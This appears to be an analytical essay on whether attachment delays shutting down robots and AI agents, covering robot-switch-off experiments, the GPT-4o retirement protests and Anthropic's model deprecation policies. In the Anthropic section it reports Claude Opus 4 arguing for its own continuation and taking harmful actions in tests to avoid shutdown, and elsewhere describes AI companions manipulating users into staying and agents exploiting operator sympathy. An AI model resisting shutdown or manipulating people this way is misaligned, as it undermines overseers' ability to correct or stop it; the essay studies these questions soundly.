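People liked the chatty robot more, but Horstmann and colleagues found no sign that liking a robot led people to wait longer before switching it off, so fondness may not explain the delay. Liking a robot was, however, associated with more stress afterwards. Carpenter's technicians similarly said they felt sad about a destroyed robot but that this hadn't affected their decision to send it.

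In *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024) told people beforehand to turn the robot off when they had finished the task, whereas participants in the previous experiment were free to leave it on. The 106 participants, students in Hungary, talked in English with a Nao robot about a route across a board of illustrated tiles. Some directed the robot, some took turns with it as equals, and others described a route to it. When they went to turn it off, the robot said, "Please, don't turn me off. I'm afraid of the dark."

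Thirty-five people (33 percent) did not turn it off at that point. The proportion was similar whether they had directed the robot (10 of 35), worked as its equal (13 of 38) or only described a route (12 of 33). But some of the 35 told the experimenter, who was behind a partition in the same room, that they didn't know what to do. The experimenter assured them that turning Nao off was safe and would not harm it, and the paper indicates that they then did so. So it is misleading to say that a third of the participants obeyed the robot.

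The average decision took 19.6 seconds. *Ember-robot interakciók egyes pszichológiai aspektusai*, Őrsi's dissertation on the psychology of human-robot interaction, reports that even the quickest group hesitated for 8 seconds on average. Participants who had directed the robot rejected its request more quickly, but the few who accepted it took longer. This is mildly reassuring about field operators, who also direct their robots.

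Őrsi and colleagues conclude that people with more positive attitudes towards robots were more likely to leave Nao on. The evidence for this is weak. Participants filled in an attitude questionnaire before meeting the robot, and a direct comparison found no reliable difference in negative attitudes between those who turned Nao off and those who didn't. A statistical model that included all the measured attitudes and other factors did not fit the data reliably either. The effect appeared only in a three-factor model that the researchers settled on after trying several versions. In that model, each extra point of negative attitude multiplied the odds of turning Nao off by 1.67.

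In the same model, tension was linked to leaving the robot on, but the researchers measured tension after the decision. One of the statements they used was "I was very unsure whether I should turn NAO off". Someone who had just failed to turn it off would naturally agree with that, so the link is weak evidence of what caused the hesitation.

### Death or sleep

In *It was Tragic*, Oberlender and Erel (2025) studied how people perceive a robot losing power. They used an industrial arm with seven joints, which is more like the gripper on a bomb-disposal robot than Nao is. Forty students sorted long and short screws for about two minutes while the arm nodded at them, leaned over the screws and scanned from side to side. A hidden operator triggered these movements, which the researchers had designed to make the arm look interested. They told the students that the arm was collecting data to learn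 how to sort.

A researcher then asked each student to press the power switch to "prevent overheating". For half of them, all the motors lost power at once and the arm collapsed, as robots usually do. For the others, the arm slowly folded in on itself before the motors lost power.

In interviews, 17 of the 20 students who saw the arm collapse described it negatively, mostly in terms of death. One said that the arm "was about to die" and called the experience "tragic", which gave the paper its title. Of the 20 who saw the arm fold, 17 described the movement neutrally, typically as going to sleep. Eighteen students in the first group wanted a different shutdown movement, compared with four in the second. Several in the first group suggested that the arm should lower or fold itself, although they had not seen the version that did.

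Oberlender and Erel say that all 40 students anthropomorphized the movement. That seems too strong, because they counted remarks such as "It gently returned to its place", which a person could also make about a garage door. The students' talk of death is harder to dismiss, though people also say that a phone has died. The arm had also spent two minutes behaving like a curious animal, so a field robot that moves only when its operator drives it may make a weaker impression.

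More importantly, the experiment measured how the students interpreted the shutdown, not whether they were willing to carry it out. They saw the arm collapse only after they had pressed the switch, so their dismay can't have delayed them. The researchers also did not time them. Someone who had seen the collapse might hesitate the next time, but each student pressed the switch only once.

### Reasons to pause

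None of the four experiments measured attachment as a tie to one particular robot. Participants had spent about ten minutes at most with their robots, roughly as long as people in the Pleo experiment had spent with the toy dinosaur. The participants may have hesitated for several reasons other than attachment.

Surprise best explains the longest delays in Horstmann's experiment. The robot had said nothing personal for ten minutes before it suddenly said it was scared, and people needed time to make sense of this. In Őrsi's interviews, 51 of the 106 participants mentioned surprise.

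People may also hesitate because they are unsure what the experimenter wants. Horstmann and colleagues asked participants whether the announcement had sounded like a request or a free choice, and the answers averaged close to the middle of the scale. Three of the 14 people who left the robot on said one reason was that they had been free to choose. Őrsi's participants had clear instructions, but they may have wondered whether the robot's plea changed those instructions. Bartneck's participants received the order to switch the robot off moments before it begged, and all 38 obeyed.

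People may also **respect a stated request**. Six of Horstmann's 14 said they did not want to act against the robot's will. Someone can grant a stranger's request out of politeness, without affection and perhaps without much thought about whether the stranger deserves it. Boos, Herzog and colleagues, in *A Compliance–Reactance Framework for Evaluating Human-Robot Interaction*, distinguish between compliance as behaviour and compliance as a feeling, and leaving a robot on is evidence only of the behaviour.

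**Fear of damaging the equipment** stopped at least a few people from switching the robot off. Two of Horstmann's 14 were afraid of doing something wrong, and a participant in Őrsi's study was "afraid of ruining it". Students handling an expensive robot that belongs to somebody else have good reason to be careful.

Eight of the 14 people who left the robot on in Horstmann's study said they felt sorry for it, so nearly one in five of those who heard its plea left it on at least partly out of pity. But they were responding to what the robot had just said. Another Nao playing the same recording would presumably have had the same effect, whereas a crew attached to its robot would care which robot it was.

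### In an emergency and at the end of a shift

Current field robots don't beg to be left on, so the closest match to them in these experiments is Horstmann's robot that made no plea. Of 42 people, 41 switched it off, after about five seconds on average. Even that robot was a talking humanoid, and Yang and colleagues found that people tend to feel less for machines that look less human.

Operators also have practice. None of Horstmann's participants had switched off a Nao before, and 11 needed help to do it. A technician who has powered down the same robot a hundred times is no longer surprised when it slumps and knows it will start again in the morning, so repetition should remove most of the reasons for pausing that these experiments found. He also works under orders, and can ask over the radio if he is unsure about them. But he could become attached to a robot after working with it for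 months, and ten minutes in a laboratory is too short for that to happen.

A ten-second pause before switching a robot off is harmless at the end of a shift but could be disastrous in an emergency. *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements* (1987) reports that people typically take 50 to 200 milliseconds to perceive a danger, before they decide whether to hit the stop button. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walking pace, covers at most 30 centimetres in that time. In Horstmann's experiment, people who heard the plea waited an average of 5.3 seconds longer than people who didn't. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second would travel about eight metres during that extra delay.

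Nobody in the experiments was in a hurry, though, and someone who sees a robot about to crush a colleague probably won't hesitate out of concern for the robot. The risk of hesitation is greater when the danger is uncertain. In the 1987 model, a person deciding whether to press the button can err by missing a real threat or by stopping a safe movement. In a simple version, the operator should press when the probability of a real threat exceeds c/L, where c is the cost of stopping and L is the cost of the injury if he doesn't. If an injury would cost $100,000 and a stop wastes $1,000 of work, he should press at anything above 1 percent. If the stop would also make the robot fall and do $9,000 of damage, the threshold rises to 10 percent. Affection would raise the threshold he uses further, so he would wait for stronger evidence of danger.

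Engineers can make stopping a robot depend less on the operator's decision. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual from the American workplace safety regulator, describes a hand-held enabling device with three positions. The robot can move only while the operator holds the device in the middle position, and it stops if he lets go or squeezes hard. An operator who was reluctant to stop the robot would have to keep holding the device in that position.

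Spot, the four-legged robot that the Seattle police bought, cuts its motor power if a registered control device stops checking in, according to Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services*. This protects people when the link fails, but while the controller is still checking in, the operator has to press stop, so the cutoff doesn't help if the operator hesitates.

### Sitting down before the power goes

Some robots already shut down gently, for mechanical reasons. Boston Dynamics warns that Spot drops if its motors suddenly lose power, and recommends a routine command that makes it sit down first. There is also a faster command. AgiBot's *Shutdown Guide*, for a humanoid robot, recommends switching to a damping mode before letting the joints go limp, while a person supports the robot from behind. In an emergency, the operator skips the damping mode and lets the joints go limp immediately. ISO, the international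 standards body, is still reviewing a draft safety standard for industrial robots that have to balance actively.

A gentle shutdown could make people more willing to switch a robot off. It reduces the risk of damage, and Oberlender and Erel's results suggest that it also looks less like killing something. An operator who thinks of his robot as asleep has little reason to feel guilty, because sleep is temporary.

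But the gentle movement also made the arm seem more alive. On scales from 1 to 5, students who saw it fold rated it 3.09 for how animate it seemed, compared with 2.68 among those who saw it collapse. They also rated it more intelligent (3.61 against 3.05) and somewhat more likeable (3.84 against 3.49), although the last difference could be due to chance. In Bartneck's experiment, people took longer to switch off a robot that acted intelligently and agreeably. If the same is true of a robot that folds up gently every evening, its operator might find routine shutdowns easier but be more reluctant to scrap it.

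Engineering reasons are enough to justify shutting field robots down gently, and the routine can look like parking a machine. Spot has to sit down so that it doesn't fall, but it doesn't need to lower its head or sigh. A spoken objection would be worse than either, because it was the only thing in Horstmann's experiment that led many people to leave the robot on.

An emergency stop should be as gentle on the robot as it can be without becoming too slow to be safe. According to Universal Robots, which makes industrial arms, the standard categories of stop include one that cuts power immediately and one that brings the robot to a controlled halt before cutting power. The company uses the controlled halt for its emergency stop and the immediate cut when the robot detects a fault or exceeds a safety limit. If a controlled halt spares the equipment, the operator has one less reason to hesitate.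 A slow fold like the one in Oberlender and Erel's experiment would be a poor choice, because the arm keeps moving and could trap someone's hand.

Researchers could test whether gentle shutdowns cause hesitation by having operators switch off the same robot every day for a month. The robot would collapse for half the operators and fold down in a controlled way for the rest. Researchers would then time two more shutdowns, one in a simulated emergency and one that the operators believed would permanently erase the robot's settings. The time people take to switch off a silent robot varies little. If it varied as much among operators as it did in Horstmann's experiment, about 85 people in each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a one-second difference.

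## Does attachment to software agents affect decisions to shut them down?

A software agent consists of an AI model, a set of instructions, access to tools such as email, and usually a stored memory of earlier work. Thousands of agents can run on the same model at once. Unlike a robot, an agent has no body that can collapse when someone cuts the power, and its user can often restart it exactly as it was. Shutting one down can mean stopping its current task, deleting its memory or retiring the model it runs on, and people lose something different in each case.

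### Stopping, deleting and retiring

Stopping a task leaves the agent's model and memory intact. The user loses only the unfinished work, such as an hour of data analysis, and can restart the agent a minute later.

Deleting an agent's memory removes what distinguished that agent from others running on the same model. This is the closest equivalent to losing the robot Scooby-Doo, whose replacement would have worked just as well but had no missions painted on its head. But a user can back up an agent's memory first, in which case deleting it loses nothing.

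When a company retires a model, it stops running the model for customers, who all lose access at once, regardless of what they have stored. The company can run the model again later as long as it keeps a copy of the weights, which are the numbers that training produced.

Bomb disposal crews send in a robot to protect people from a bomb, but someone who stops a software agent in a hurry is usually protecting people from the agent itself, so hesitation gives the agent more time to do damage.

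Because software can be copied, users could in principle get back the same model with the same memory, which also makes it harder to define attachment by whether they would accept a replacement. In practice, the company usually offers them a different model. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, quotes a user of OpenAI's GPT-4o who had named their companion Rui: "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." By contrast, many users of Soulmate, a companion app that closed, tried to recreate their companions on other platforms, according to a study of 58 users cited in *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026).

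### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

The protest over GPT-4o is the best-documented case of people resisting a shutdown. OpenAI released the model in May 2024, and *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that it was the default in ChatGPT for 451 days. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it for most users. Many protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company brought GPT-4o back as an option.

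On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had restored the model because some paying users needed more time to move their work and preferred its "conversational style and warmth". The company said it had since improved the personality of its newer models and made the models' warmth adjustable, and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That is 100,000 people for every 100 million users.

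OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* states that developers can still use GPT-4o through the API, which connects other software to OpenAI's models. But Wu notes that OpenAI removed the version closest to the one in ChatGPT from the API on 17 February, and the newest fixed version left dates from November 2024. Someone who moved to the API to keep a companion therefore got an older GPT-4o. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that other users tried to build their own versions.

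The campaign to save GPT-4o was still going in October 2026, when the oldest API version was due to end, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. One supporter asked OpenAI to release the model's weights but not its training data or methods, which he compared to keeping a cooked dish without asking for the recipe.

### What the protesters had lost

Lai analysed 1,482 English-language posts from 381 accounts during the first nine days of the protest. About 27 percent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13 percent described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. Some posts did both. One user described being "in full grief mode", and another called the loss of a creative partner a blow to their business.

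People also objected to having no say. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to appeal to users' rights (27.7 percent versus 14.9 percent), but they were not reliably more likely to express grief or betrayal. A company might therefore reduce some of the protest by letting users choose, even if they remained just as attached.

Wu collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and used an AI model to classify them. About 40 percent of the posts that were clear enough to classify gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o. Of these, 37 percent mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 29 percent users' rights and 28 percent the lack of an equivalent alternative. Only 11 percent mentioned personalised help or a shared history. Many protesters may therefore have been attached to the way GPT-4o talked to everyone, whereas bomb technicians grew fond of one particular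 machine. However, the posts came from just 6,270 accounts, and each post could count towards at most two reasons.

Reddit posts also provide evidence of distress. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes how Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues studied 54,861 posts from the 30 days before and after two updates. The share of negative posts rose from 20 to 33 percent after the launch of GPT-5, and from 13 to 38 percent after the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023. Among ChatGPT posts that expressed an attachment-related loss, about 15 percent also mentioned mental health, in words such as "depressed" or "can't cope". De Freitas points out that these are signs in people's language, not clinical assessments, and that people who post on Reddit are not typical users.

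Do and colleagues compared 30 such disruptions on 19 platforms. Expressions of anxiety, stress, suicidal thoughts and grief rose immediately in the related Reddit communities, and most of these rises were larger when a change removed more of what had sustained the relationship. However, they counted a change as a disruption only if users lost access completely or there was a documented negative reaction, so their results can't show how people respond to an ordinary update. They also cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which warning people before ending an immersive AI interaction reduced their sense of loss, particularly among those who were more attached.

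### Whose decision changed?

The protesters had no power to keep GPT-4o running or switch it off. Lange argues in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* that the provider controls what a companion is, so the relationship has three parties. A soldier attached to a robot can hold it back himself, while an attached ChatGPT user can only try to influence the company.

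That influence appears to have worked in August 2025, when OpenAI reversed its decision to shut down GPT-4o after hearing from users. It names their liking for the model's warmth as one reason. Attachment therefore probably helped to change the decision, though the people who made it weren't necessarily attached to the model themselves. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to listen, since the complaints it cites came from subscribers, some of whom wanted GPT-4o for work.

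User feedback delayed GPT-4o's retirement from ChatGPT by about six months but did not prevent it. The feedback also influenced the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

The delay could have mattered for safety. As Wu notes, OpenAI had presented GPT-5 as an improvement on GPT-4o partly because it reduced "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance". In restoring GPT-4o, the company brought back a model it considered worse in this respect. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. Even if the model doesn't intend this, users may defend a model trained to be warm when the company has good reason to withdraw it.

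OpenAI had options other than keeping GPT-4o as it was or removing it. In September 2025, it confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model during a sensitive conversation, whichever model the user had selected. This may have reduced the risk, but some users complained about it too.

### Anthropic's retired models

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), the AI company Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of models it uses heavily inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Before retiring a model, Anthropic also interviews it about its development and use and records any preferences in the model's answers, but does not promise to act on them.

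Anthropic gives four reasons for concern about retiring its models. Some users value a particular model, researchers lose access to it, the model might have morally relevant preferences or experiences, and some Claude models have behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement. In fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence, and it took harmful actions when the scenario left it no other way to avoid shutdown.

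Anthropic went further for Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users of the company's chat service can still use the model, and others can request API access. When the interviewers asked about its preferences, the model's answers included an interest in sharing its "musings", so the company gave it a blog. Anthropic chose Opus 3 for these measures partly because it was "beloved by many users", including some Anthropic staff.

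This may be the clearest case of attachment influencing an organisation that controls a shutdown, since some of the people who were fond of the model worked at Anthropic. But Anthropic also cites the model's character and its value for research, so it might have made the same choice without their affection.

Anthropic made no similar promise for later models. Its *Model deprecations* lists seven more retired from its API, most recently Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 is due to follow on 22 January 2027. The petition *SAVE Claude Sonnet 4.5* had asked Anthropic to keep the model available to consumers and developers. Another petition, *Stop Killing Claude*, objected that users got only days of notice before the model left the chat service in May. These public appeals did not stop the retirement, although Anthropic has promised to preserve the model's weights.

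### Which AI systems people care about

People feel more concern for some AI systems than for others. In *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024) tested which features affect this concern. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people compare descriptions that vary in several ways at once. Each of 1,163 Americans saw 13 pairs of imaginary AIs and chose which one in each pair it would be more morally wrong to harm. The descriptions varied seven of 11 features at random.

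Each of the 11 features raised the chance that participants would choose an AI as the worse one to harm, and the table shows by how much. Unless otherwise noted, the table compares AIs that had the feature "to a great extent" with AIs that did not have it at all.

| Feature | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgments | 23.7 |
| Expresses emotions | 22.1 |
| Recognises emotions | 18.4 |
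| Cooperates with humans | 17.6 |
| Human-like body, compared with no body | 15.9 |
| Tries to avoid damage | 12.2 |
| Uses human language | 11.3 |
| Acts autonomously | 10.6 |
| Runs a complex program | 9.1 |
| High intelligence, compared with some | 8.4 |
| Robot-like body, compared with no body | 6.6 |
| Made for companionship, compared with three other purposes | 8.2 to 11.5 |

A robot-like body added only 6.6 points, so a software agent loses little by not having one. If the effects add up, an agent that speaks fluently and expresses some emotion would gain 21.4 points (11.3 for language and 10.1 for expressing emotions "somewhat"), and people might consider it worse to harm than a silent robot on tracks. That advantage would be smaller for an agent built for business, since participants showed less concern for AIs that work for a business than for companions.

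The experiment ranks these features but doesn't show how much anyone cares about AI. Participants had to choose one AI from each pair, even if they thought harming either would be fine. They also had no history with the AIs, and as Ladak and colleagues point out, answers about imaginary cases don't always match what people do.

### When an agent objects, or has become familiar

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) made people more attached to an AI, but did not give them the power to shut it down. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, they recruited 2,026 British adults to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They made the AI warmer or colder by adjusting its internal calculations. On a 100-point scale, people with the warmer versions felt about six points sadder when conversations ended than people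 with the colder ones.

At the end of the month, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye. Forty-four percent did, compared with 28 percent in a separate study where people had talked to the AI only once. But participants were not reliably more likely to say goodbye to the warmer versions than to the colder ones. A goodbye also doesn't show that someone would have refused to end the relationship, because the study was over whether or not they said goodbye.

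The study closest to the pleading robot experiments is *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), which had participants chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then send it a farewell. Some received a manipulative reply, such as the companion begging them not to leave because it needed them. People stayed longer with each of the six kinds of manipulation than without any, according to Harvard Gazette's *'I exist solely for you, remember?'* (2025). Some reported anger or guilt, so they did not necessarily stay out of sympathy. Leaving a chat also does nothing to the companion, so the experiment measured how hard it was to get away rather than how reluctant people were to shut anything down.

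*Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* comes closer to ordinary work. In this 2025 experiment, people labelled images with a chatbot that made mistakes. The researchers measured whether people would help the chatbot afterwards, but did not ask anyone to switch it off. There is no known experiment in which people had to stop or delete an agent that objected, or one they had worked with for weeks.

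Ladak and colleagues cite a study of Replika users who felt guilty for causing their chatbot's "death" by deleting the app. Here the person attached to the agent also decides whether to delete it. But such accounts don't show how many people kept an app they would otherwise have deleted, or whether keeping it did any harm.

The question is becoming more practical with personal agents that stay on and act through a user's accounts, such as OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse. None of the studies above tested them. Suppose an agent starts to behave oddly, and its user sees a 2 percent chance that it will make an unauthorised payment of $5,000, which is an average loss of $100. If pausing it would waste $10 of work, the user should pause it. He would let it continue only if he would pay more than $90 to avoid interrupting it. That seems unlikely for most people, because they can restart the agent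 after checking.

A software agent becomes harder to delete with use, even if its user feels no affection for it. After a year, it may have stored information about contacts, habits and unfinished plans that the user would have to give a new agent. Someone who refuses to delete it may be avoiding that work, just as a Ukrainian crew might keep a robot it had already adapted to conditions at the front.

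Military staff assistants, programs that help a headquarters summarise reports or draft plans, raise the same problem, and the studies above don't cover them either. If a commander suspected that an enemy had tampered with the assistant, the staff might resist losing it mid-operation because they needed it. As with a spare robot, an identical assistant on standby, with a clean backup of the memory, would help show whether they were resisting out of need or attachment.

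A proper experiment is fairly easy to run with software, because researchers can give everyone the same agent. Participants could work with either a warm or a neutral version for a month. The agent would then do something clearly unauthorised, and the researchers would measure how quickly people stopped it. Some agents would object to being stopped while others stayed silent, and some participants would know that a backup existed. If the share of people who stopped the agent within a minute fell from 90 to 80 percent, detecting the difference would take about 200 people in each group. Kirk and colleagues recruited ten times that number.

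### Is reluctance a distortion?

People who worry about attachment often say it distorts judgment, which assumes that the machine has no interests of its own. When Marc Whittaker shielded his dog Anax from gunfire, he was right that a bullet would hurt the dog, even though the army classed Anax as equipment. If an AI system could also be harmed, a person who felt nothing about deleting it would be overlooking a possible harm.

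Caution makes sense even without certainty about this, because deleting the last copy of a model is irreversible, while Anthropic calls keeping the weights a "low-cost" step. Even a small chance of doing serious harm could justify that cost. Fiora Starlight (2026) goes further in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, arguing that many models, especially older Claude models, are strongly averse to retirement, so retiring them is disrespectful and makes future models less safe.

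The best argument on the other side is that people's sympathy depends on how a system behaves, which may reveal nothing about whether it can be harmed. Horstmann's robot stayed on because of a line its designers had written. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of people who don't want to die, so a model could produce moving objections to shutdown without having any interests. Anthropic itself warns that a model's interview answers can depend on the context. Starlight reports that newer models are less averse to retirement, but suggests that they may have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with the company. If aversion shows that retirement harms a model, and a lack of aversion shows that the model is already damaged, it is hard to see what answer would count against the theory.

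If AI systems have no interests, reluctance to shut them down wastes money and can cause users real distress. It could also be dangerous, because an agent that had learned to avoid shutdown could exploit its operator's sympathy, making the operator least willing to stop it when the need was greatest.

Ladak and colleagues discuss a proposal by the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza that designers should make AI systems evoke reactions that match how much the systems actually matter morally. People's feelings would then be a better guide to which systems matter, but designers would first have to know this themselves.

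Even if AI systems have interests, attachment is a poor guide to them. Opus 3 stayed available partly because people loved it. Less popular models presumably share any interest it has in continuing to run, but attachment would lead people to protect their favourites and neglect the rest.

The two sides disagree least about stopping a dangerous task. A pause does little harm to an agent that keeps its memory, even if the agent has interests, and people restrain other humans who are about to hurt someone. On either view, hesitating then is harmful. They disagree most about permanent deletion. Keeping a copy lets people postpone that decision, although it would not satisfy Starlight, who objects to taking models out of service at all.
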